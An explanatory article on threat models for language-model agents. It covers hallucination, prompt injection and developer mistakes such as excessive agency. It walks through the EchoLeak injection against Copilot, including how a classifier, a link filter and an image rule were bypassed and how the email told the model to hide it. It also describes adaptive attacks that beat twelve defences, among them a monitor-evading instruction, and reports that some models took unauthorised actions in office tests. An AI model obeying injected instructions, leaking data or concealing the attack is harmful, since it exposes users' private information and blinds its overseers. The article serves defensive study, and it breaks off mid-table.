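# Hallucination, adversarial input and developer misuse as joint assumptions in AI security threat models

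## What is a threat model, and what do the three assumptions say?

A threat model is a statement of what a system must protect, from whom or what, and under which assumptions. Engineers write one before they choose defences because no defence works against everything, so they have to decide which dangers to address. The threat model for a bank's website might include thieves who guess passwords but leave out thieves who bribe the bank's programmers. If a thief later gets in through bribery, the designers have not broken a promise, because they never claimed to protect the site against it.

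Many threat models for programs built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assume that the model will sometimes be wrong (hallucination), that some of its input will be hostile (adversarial input), and that the people who build on it will make mistakes (developer misuse). These three assumptions summarize points that different documents make in different words, and they are not an official list from any standard.

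### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token according to probabilities learned from a very large amount of writing.

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at a given moment. It holds the user's request, any document the model has to read, and the developer's standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt. A system prompt can be a few lines or a few pages long and contain instructions such as "summarise the user's email and keep it short". No firm boundary separates these parts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes how trusted instructions and untrusted data reach the model as a single stream of tokens.

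A language model on its own can only write text, so developers give it tools, which are functions it can call to do things like read a file or send an email. The model writes a request, and ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context window. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Agents typically work in a loop, with the result of one call shaping the next.

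An email assistant shows how these pieces fit together. The example adapts a scenario from *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit software security project. (OWASP (2026) is a newer edition of the list.) A user wants summaries of her incoming mail, and the developer picks a ready-made mail tool that can send messages as well as read them, although the task only requires reading. This morning's messages include a letter from a clinic with the user's test results.

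### The parts of a threat model

Assets are the things of value. Here they are the contents of the mailbox and the user's reputation, since anything the tool sends goes out under the user's name.

The adversary is whoever might harm the assets, and a threat model describes the adversary by what they can do. An early draft of security guidance from the IETF, the body that develops technical standards for the internet, even defined a threat model as a description of the attacker's assumed capabilities. Attacking the email assistant takes only modest capabilities, since anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model by emailing her. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such attacks need neither access to the model's internals nor an earlier break-in.

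A definition that mentions only attackers is too narrow for a system that can do harm without one. Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), a standard for evaluating the security of IT products, uses the wider term "threat agent", which covers hackers, accidents and well-meaning users who make errors.

A trust boundary is the line across which a less trusted part of a system sends requests to a more trusted part. In the assistant, it runs between the model, which writes a request such as "open message 14", and the software that can open the mailbox.

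The trusted computing base is on the other side of that line. It consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. "Trusted" here means that security depends on a part, whether or not the part deserves trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system and the isolation mechanisms in the trusted computing base, but not the model. Tools and their output are generally excluded too, except for any component that helps enforce the rules.

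Those rules are the policy, which specifies the actions and information flows that the system allows. A sensible policy for the assistant would let it read this one mailbox and forbid it to send, delete or alter anything. The reference monitor checks every requested action against the policy and permits or rejects it. The policy and the monitor both belong to the trusted computing base. If the model tries to forward the clinic's letter and the monitor blocks it, no security violation has occurred by the paper's definition, because the action was not carried out.

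Designers arrange these parts by principles a good deal older than language models:

- Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. The assistant would get a mail tool that can read and do nothing else.
- Complete mediation means checking every request against the policy, with no way round the check. If the assistant also had a calendar tool that emails invitations, those emails would have to pass the monitor as well.
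- Information-flow control means labelling data by source or sensitivity and restricting where labelled data may go. The clinic's letter, with the label "private", could appear in the summary on the user's screen but could not travel to an outside address.

### Two jobs for one word

In a threat model, an assumption is something taken as given about the attacker, the components or the people. The security argument depends on it. People use the word for two opposite purposes.

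*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, assumes that no attacker has taken over the computers at either end of a connection, but that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel" between them. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes this passage and points out that it puts some threats in scope and others out of scope. Under the first assumption, a protocol designer doesn't have to protect against a compromised end computer, which Rescorla and Korver thought extraordinarily difficult. The second requires the designer to plan for an attacker who can read every message.

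The Common Criteria give the two different names. Under this standard, the statement of a security problem can contain threats, organisational security policies and assumptions. A threat is an adverse action by a threat agent on an asset, and the product or its surroundings must counter it. An organisational security policy is a rule that somebody in authority imposes, for instance that only administrators with a certain clearance may manage a file server, and the product or its surroundings must enforce it. An assumption, in this standard's narrow sense, is a favourable condition in the product's surroundings, such as that users will not write down their passwords, or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators take these conditions as true and do not test them. The standard therefore forbids any assumption about how the product itself behaves, because that is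 what the evaluators have to examine.

So "assume X will happen" belongs with the threats and adds work for the designer, while "assume X will not happen" belongs with the assumptions in the narrow sense and removes it. Hallucination, adversarial input and developer misuse all add work. In the vocabulary of the Common Criteria they would mostly count as threats. That holds even for developer misuse if the product under evaluation is the model or the tool, because the careless developer is then one more well-meaning user who makes errors. (Administrators usually get the opposite treatment: Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025) records that evaluations typically assume they follow the product's policies at all times.)

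The two kinds of assumption also have different consequences when they are wrong. A security argument that relies on users not writing down their passwords fails if they do. If a model turned out never to hallucinate, the designer would have prepared for hallucination unnecessarily, but the system would be no less secure. A pessimistic assumption can still be too mild. A designer who prepares for hostile emails but forgets hostile calendar invitations has implicitly assumed that the calendar is safe.

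A threat model can also guard against model failure without claiming that the model will fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about how the model behaves. It neither asserts nor rules out that the model has harmful aims or a hidden backdoor, and it requires the security argument to hold either way. For the designer, this is much the same as expecting failure, since the argument cannot rely on the model behaving well. This position is probably easier to defend, because nobody has to show that a particular model will fail.

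### The three assumptions, one at a time

**Hallucination** is false or unsupported model output that arises without an attacker, including any action based on that output. The assumption is that the model will sometimes hallucinate even when every input is honest. For example, the email assistant might report that the dentist has moved an appointment to Tuesday when no message mentions Tuesday. The report is unsupported even if the appointment turns out to be on Tuesday.

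*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses "hallucination" for fabrications that an attacker provokes, for instance by adding misleading details to a patient description that the model then confidently elaborates. For a threat model, it is cleaner to class these as adversarial input, since an attacker causes them. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, similarly distinguishes threats caused by crafted inputs from those caused by the model's own defects when the inputs are benign, and has a separate class for combinations.

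**Adversarial input** is input that someone has written or altered to make the model behave as they want, whatever the user or developer intended. The assumption is that some of it will reach the model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a student who hides a request for a high mark in an essay, in case a language model marks it.

The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is adversarial input that the model treats as an instruction. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) calls an injection direct when the adversary controls the task that the user sets, and indirect when the task is innocent but the adversary controls something the agent reads while doing it, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. Adversarial input does not have to contain an instruction. For example, if a message gives a false new address for a friend,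 an assistant that believes it will send the next letter to the wrong person.

Even this assumption usually comes with another that favours the defender. *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, for example, assumes that the adversary cannot modify the model's parameters or the software that runs the agent, which limits the attacks the defender has to consider.

**Developer misuse** occurs when people who build or configure a system on a model use the model or its tools incorrectly, by mistake or through carelessness. The assumption is that some developers will do this. For example, a developer might write a reference monitor with a bug that lets certain requests through unchecked.

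In everyday speech, "misuse" can also mean abuse, as when a developer builds an email assistant to read other people's email. This is called deliberate developer misuse. The Common Criteria likewise list accidental development errors and deliberately added malicious code as separate causes of vulnerabilities. The main subject here is mistakes, which call for different remedies than abuse does. Safer default settings or a colleague's review can help a careless developer, but they do little against a hostile one, who may be the person who writes the policy.

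Each of the three assumptions holds if the problem it describes occurs at all, so a model that hallucinates half as often as its predecessor still satisfies the first. The frequency does affect how much a designer should spend on the problem.

Other authors divide the field differently. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* names adversarial prompts, hallucinations and harmful outputs as the categories on which research concentrates, and adds misconfigured agents only afterwards. OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks includes rough counterparts to the three assumptions. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first and misinformation, the nearest thing to hallucination, ranks seventh. Excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, ranks third.

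### One wrong action, three routes

Suppose that the user asks for her morning summary and the assistant forwards the clinic's letter to a stranger.

The model may have invented the recipient, with no malicious email in the inbox. In this case, the letter ends by suggesting that the patient share the results with her family doctor. Along with the summary, the model produces a call to the send function and fills in a plausible address for the doctor, which appears in no message and belongs to someone else.

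Alternatively, the model may have followed an instruction in a received email. Suppose the inbox also contains a message from a stranger, with a line telling any software that reads it to forward the latest message from the clinic to a given address. The model treats the line as an instruction and complies. This is indirect prompt injection. OWASP describes a similar scenario, in which a malicious email leads the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

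The developer's mistake came earlier, when he connected a mail tool with a send function that the task never needed. Unlike the other two failures, this mistake sends nothing by itself. The send function could sit unused for years until the model invented an address or an outsider's instruction triggered it. But neither the invented address nor the instruction could have caused the letter to be emailed if the tool had only been able to read.

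Some developer mistakes cause harm without a trigger. For example, a developer who saves all the summaries in a public folder has already exposed the test results. Data can also still leave the system by other routes after the send function is removed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app that sent users' conversations off the machine in the web address of an invisible image.

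## Why can the model's output not be trusted, with or without an attacker?

In two of the three routes to the forwarded letter, the model wrote the harmful request, once because it invented an address and once because it followed a stranger's instruction. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues (2024) trace both faults to the way language models work. Their article appeared in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. All four authors work at Microsoft, where Russinovich is chief technology officer of the cloud business, Azure.

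Language models are probabilistic, so they can make mistakes even without an attacker. A model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) hold a compressed, imperfect version of the training text, because billions of parameters cannot store trillions of tokens word for word. The model usually picks each token at random from the more likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. People can also phrase a request in countless ways, and a model that handles one phrasing may fail on another. A model might recall a fact correctly only 99% of the time, or for only 99% of plausible phrasings.

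Turning off the random draw would not fix this, since a model whose most likely answer is wrong would then give that wrong answer every time. One successful test gives a developer only weak evidence that the output is reliable, because an assistant that summarises the clinic's letter correctly once may add a false appointment the next time.

Russinovich and colleagues conclude that there is no simple fix, and that people should build and use these systems "on the assumption that they will sometimes fail in these directions". That assumption is very close to the first two in the threat model. Whether it is still justified depends on why and how often each failure occurs now.

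### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The explanation follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, its developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful output.

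Pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. The proof compares writing with an easier job, which is sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half plausible errors picked at random. Use the base model to sort them, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold and rejecting it otherwise. Then:

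error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each correct date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements from above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model sorts them badly, and when the other two terms are small, it must also write many false ones.

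For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the researchers can say roughly how many. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning builds on a method of Alan Turing's, which estimates the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that occurs only once. Many one-off birthdays suggest many more that the training text never mentioned, and for those the model has nothing to go on. (An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), contains a simpler version of this result, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".)

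The family doctor's address in the email assistant's case is a fact of this kind, since no pattern in language leads to it.

Other hallucinations have other causes. A model may be poor at a task even when the prompt contains the information it needs. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is one. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. Models also repeat errors from their training text. Because a model builds on the words it has already written, an early error can lead to more. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model that begins its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No" and then invents an explanation to match.

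Post-training removes many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues think many remain because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine were graded this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know".

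They propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is nine points at a target of 90%. At that target, a model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it would do better to abstain. Their argument shows convincingly that common tests reward guessing. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current products comes from that reward, and a developer could presumably penalise wrong answers in training however public tests are scored.

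The same work also shows that hallucination is not inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can give up some calibration. So in one sense hallucination has a simple fix, which is to answer far fewer questions, but an email assistant built that way would be too limited to sell. Developers lack a way to keep the breadth of a general model while eliminating all of its false statements.

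### How often models hallucinate now

The hallucination rate depends on the task. In 2024 Russinovich and colleagues gave a range from 2% for some models on short summaries to 50% in specialised fields such as law and healthcare. They also cited a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 28.6% of cases on medical documents, compared with 39.6% for its predecessor GPT-3.5. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up a reference in their own article, with a link to a paper on astrophysics, and they left it in and labelled it.

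Those figures are now history. More recent ones come mostly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, lists several:

| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified), correct | about 46% | 70.2% |
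| Questions with a false premise, honest response | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Input hallucination, missing capability | 61.8% | 84.8% |
| Input hallucination, missing context | 80.8% | 93.8% |

The first row is not a hallucination rate, because a model that fails to answer correctly may have admitted that it didn't know. The last two rows matter more for agents. Earlier models often invented results from tools they didn't have. Mythos Preview was more likely to say that the tool was missing, but it still failed in about 15% of cases on the capability test.

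OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on conversations in which users had reported an error. OpenAI warns that such conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates overstate what an ordinary user would see.

In an experiment described in the same card, and closer to the email assistant, OpenAI placed models in realistic office software, including email, messaging and sales programs, and gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI also gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the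 rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Under that policy, Astra still sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 1.4% of the relevant cases.

OpenAI does not call these outcomes hallucinations, and some are probably misreadings of an unclear request. It also made the tasks deliberately difficult. But these are perhaps the most useful figures on model error available for a threat model, because they measure wrong actions, while the other tests only measure wrong statements. Error rates can also change quickly between models. Without the approval policy, the rate fell by about four fifths from one model to the next, though not to zero.

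### Why models follow instructions in their data

The second failure arises because instructions and data share one stream of tokens. During pretraining, a model learns nothing about which text has authority, because it is trained only to predict the next token. Developers teach that distinction in post-training, with examples of instructions to follow and instructions to ignore. As Russinovich and colleagues explain, the model then has to generalise from those examples to every email that anyone might write, and it does so imperfectly and with some randomness. If an email contains a line formatted like a system message, a well-trained model will usually summarise the line but may sometimes obey it.

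The confusion can happen without an attacker. Russinovich and colleagues describe a customer-service model that receives an internal price list, a customer's purchase history and the customer's email, and has to write a reply with a discounted price. The model may treat the email as a reason to include the whole price list. Since nobody intended this, it counts as the model's own error.

Their third failure is the jailbreak, in which the user writes a prompt that gets the model to break its developers' rules. This is also adversarial input, but here the attacker is the user. The user of the email assistant has little reason to attack her own mailbox. A company that puts a chatbot on its website is more exposed, and the article mentions a user who talked a customer-service chatbot into granting large discounts.

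Jailbreaks work because the training text contains plenty of material that developers don't want the model to produce, and post-training makes such output less likely but not impossible. Some also work because the model imitates people. In the Crescendo attack, which Russinovich helped develop, the user makes a series of slightly escalating requests, each building on the last answer. This also works on humans, and the model learned to continue conversations as a person would. Russinovich and colleagues therefore see a lasting tension between responding like a human and following the rules.

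### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. The paper draws on the description given by Aim Security, the firm that discovered the injection. The attacker needed no account at the victim's organisation and only had to send one email.

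The email looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot's search step could pull the email into the context window along with internal documents. The email's instructions then led the model to add the most sensitive details in the context window to a web address and put that address in its answer as the location of an image. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, and the request sent the details to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't click on anything.

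Several defences stood in the way, and the researchers got past each one:

- A classifier scanned incoming text for injections. The email phrased its instructions as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch other addresses on request.

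The email also told the model not to mention it, so the answer gave the employee no hint of where the trouble came from.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fully fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no use against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair if they mean the attack worked on a product in use. It was a demonstration by researchers, and there is no evidence that anyone stole data with it.

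Copilot could not send email in this case. As in the attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, the data leaked another way, because other software treated the model's answer as safe to display.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The EchoLeak email got past one classifier, which raises the question of whether a better one would have stopped it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

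Nasr and colleagues objected that most evaluations of defences use a fixed list of known attacks, or an automatic attack that nobody has adapted to the defence. A real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. They therefore assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and chose a method likely to beat each defence.

In each automatic method, a program repeatedly proposes candidate attacks, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to propose better candidates. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. Another, a genetic algorithm, uses a language model to suggest changes to the most successful candidates. A third uses the target model's gradients, which requires access to its parameters. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break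 the defences by hand.

| How the defence works | Defences | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% success against the first two, up to 98% against RPO |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, and 96% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
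| Runs a hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 76% to 95% against MELON |

Far fewer attacks succeeded in the earlier tests, which used a fixed set of attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

Many successful attacks did not look like attacks. One was a statement that company policy required the model to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A detector that flagged such sentences would also flag many legitimate office emails. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. The program, which had full knowledge of this defence, wrote an attack that included an instruction for any system doing a summary to ignore the malicious part.

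The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure. They tested each defence mainly on its own, although they report that combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. The search program also received the detectors' confidence scores as feedback, which somebody emailing a stranger's assistant would not get. But the human competitors had only limited information, and they succeeded in every scenario. In a comparison on a selected subset of scenarios, the humans collectively succeeded every time and the search program 69% of the time.

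So a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they use few resources and stop unsophisticated attackers. All twelve defences change the model, its prompt, or its input or output text, so the results are not direct evidence about controls that limit what a deceived model can do.

### Injection rates in 2026

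Developers have since made a lot of progress. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives results from a test of indirect injection by the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases. For the previous version, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

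GPT-6 Astra came out later, and OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is safer to compare with its predecessor's than with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different versions of the test. OpenAI's has 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's, according to TechFeed, has 1,130. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on OpenAI's version and 20.0% on Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

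An attack's success depends on the setting as much as on the model. A February 2026 VentureBeat report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attack that failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of attempts succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, and that results were much worse in a web browser.

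Opus 5 seems to have closed most of that gap. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that injection has no fix, and it would have been hard to predict in 2025. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

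Zero successful attacks out of 129 is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, a true success rate of about 2% would still produce no successes about one time in fourteen, and future attackers will not choose their attacks at random. The Gray Swan figures have a related weakness, since they come from a curated collection of existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues warned about this kind of test, although attacks written for a competition are presumably harder to resist than most.

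OpenAI's improvement did come from a method that fits their advice. They had observed that training against a fixed list of attacks failed in older work on image recognition, while training against attacks that a program kept improving during training gave real protection, at least against attacks of that kind. OpenAI trained Astra in much this way, against an automated attacker.

In 2024, Russinovich and colleagues considered hallucination, jailbreaks and injection inherent in the models of the time, but were more confident that the first two would persist in any language model. That caution seems right, because injection may prove easier to solve. A model needs only to learn whose instructions to follow, whereas training cannot supply facts that the training text lacks. Published injection success rates are still above zero on most tests, however, so a threat model written today should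 assume that some injections will succeed.

### One failure in fifty

If the email assistant hallucinates in 2% of its tasks and a malicious email succeeds 2% of the time, the dangers are different even though the rates are the same.

If a model hallucinates with probability p on each task, it will produce an average of pN hallucinations over N tasks. At a p of 2%, a thousand morning summaries would contain about 20. These errors occur wherever the model happens to be weak, and most will be harmless, such as the wrong day for a dentist appointment. The designer can measure p on a sample of ordinary email and plan for that many errors.

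An attacker needs only one success, chooses the input, and can try again. If each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 2%:

- 1 attempt gives 2%.
- 10 attempts give about 18%.
- 100 attempts give about 87%.

The same formula applies to hallucinations, and the chance of at least one in 100 tasks is also 87%. But a single random error in 100 summaries is a nuisance, while a successful injection can send the attacker the letter he wanted. Attackers can also exploit hallucinations, for instance by publishing malicious software under a package name that models tend to invent, but they still have to wait for the model to make the mistake.

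Published results show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for an older model at three different numbers of attempts. The table compares these rates and the newer figures with what the formula predicts from the first attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent |
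|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In every row the attacker did worse than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If a certain email always works on one of 50 assistants and never on the other 49, an attempt on an assistant picked at random has a 2% chance of success. Sending the same email to that assistant 100 times still has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. When some targets are easier than others, the average success rate always rises more slowly with repeated attempts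 than the formula predicts.

Other dependencies help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, which is how the search programs of Nasr and colleagues reached success rates of 90% or more. An email that deceives one company's assistant will also probably deceive the same product at another company. But a defender who notices the failed attempts can block the sender or change the filter before the attack succeeds.

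The formula is therefore more useful to a designer as a warning that low rates add up than as a forecast. If each attempt against Opus 5 independently has a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after about 350 emails. The true number could be far higher for a well-protected mailbox or lower for an attacker who adapts, and tests that stop at 15 attempts are too short to show which.

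## Why assume that developers will make mistakes?

The damage from each failure depends on what the developer has allowed the model to do. The email assistant could forward the clinic's letter only because someone had given it a send function. OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers this kind of mistake.

### Excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a language model, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It lists hallucination and prompt injection as common triggers. Hallucination can result from a badly written but innocent prompt or from a weak model. Injected prompts may come from a malicious user, a compromised tool that the agent called earlier, or another agent in the same system.

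A trigger leads to a damaging action only if the system permits that action. OWASP gives three root causes for systems that permit too much:

- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the task doesn't require. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. Another developer tries out a tool, replaces it with a better one, and forgets to disconnect the first.
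- Excessive permissions means that a tool has more rights in other systems than it needs. For example, a tool that only reads from a database logs in with an account that can also add, alter and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy means that nobody has to approve a high-impact action before the agent carries it out. For example, a tool deletes a user's documents without asking her to confirm.

Functionality and permission are easy to confuse. In the email assistant, the functionality is the mail tool's send function, and the permission is the right to send mail, which the mail service grants when the tool logs in. If the tool logged in with read-only access, it would still have the send function, but every attempt to use it would fail.

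Under OWASP's definition, an agent with any of these faults is vulnerable even while it works correctly, because the fault is in what the system would allow if the model went wrong.

### Other common mistakes

Sharing one powerful account among all users is a form of excessive permissions. In OWASP's example, a tool meant to read the current user's files connects with an account that can open everyone's files. If the model then requests the wrong person's file, the storage system won't block the request, because the account has permission to open it.

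Some developers use the system prompt as access control. They write a rule like "never show a customer another customer's orders" and rely on the model to obey. It usually will, but a hallucination or an injection can make it break the rule. OWASP advises developers to enforce permissions in the system that holds the data. Putting a password in the system prompt is a related mistake, since a model can repeat anything in its context window. OWASP's 2025 list has a separate entry for system prompt leakage.

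Another mistake is to pass the model's output to other software without checking it, for instance by running a database command exactly as the model wrote it. OWASP calls this improper output handling and lists it separately from excessive agency. EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot, relied on such unchecked output.

### How often developers make these mistakes

Most of the available counts of developer mistakes concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to tools. Developers offer a tool by writing an MCP server, which any application that supports the protocol can use.

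*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Common faults included missing authentication and poor input checking. The study also found that 5.5% of the servers had tool poisoning, where the description that tells the model how to use a tool contains harmful instructions. Tool poisoning is usually an attack, so the 7.2% figure is the better guide to developers' mistakes.

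*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested running servers on the public internet. Of more than 21,000 detectable instances, Padilla confirmed 640 as MCP servers in production use and probed 414 of them during July 2026. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities, including some that let an outsider inject commands into a database. Of the 414 servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Across the 640 confirmed servers, 687 tools could run operating-system commands with no access controls, so they could do almost anything the server's own account could do.

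These figures probably overstate the problem in some respects. A server that offers public weather data doesn't need a login, and other servers may use a different kind of authentication. Companies also tend to keep their more carefully run servers off the public internet, so Padilla could not have tested them. Padilla found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days and inferred that developers deploy quickly without a security review, but many of those servers may have been short-lived experiments.

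Some developers also neglect their projects. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects from six online markets and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. A developer who builds on an abandoned server is unlikely to get fixes for its flaws.

Even a careful check of a tool can go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) studied an MCP registry, a public list of available servers. Half of the servers with more than one version had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address between versions, and 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Many of these changes may be ordinary maintenance. But the registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions, so a developer who approved a tool in March cannot use the registry to see whether its definition had changed by June.

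These studies show that many servers lack basic safeguards, which is enough to justify assuming that some developers will make mistakes. None of the studies measures how often a developer's mistake leads to harm.

### The same model with ten system prompts

Surveys of servers reveal little about system prompts because outsiders seldom see them. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) measured how much the wording of an email agent's system prompt matters.

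The test used 1,000 phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a malicious link, and 1,000 legitimate ones. A language model wrote the emails, but the phishing links came from lists of real phishing sites. The phishing emails were the kind that deceives people, and Litvak did not design them as prompt injections. For each email, the agent had to decide whether to proceed with the links or block them. Litvak tried 11 models with ten system prompts each, which gave 220,000 decisions.

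Six of the prompts described the agent's general attitude. The results are averages over the 11 models:

| System prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
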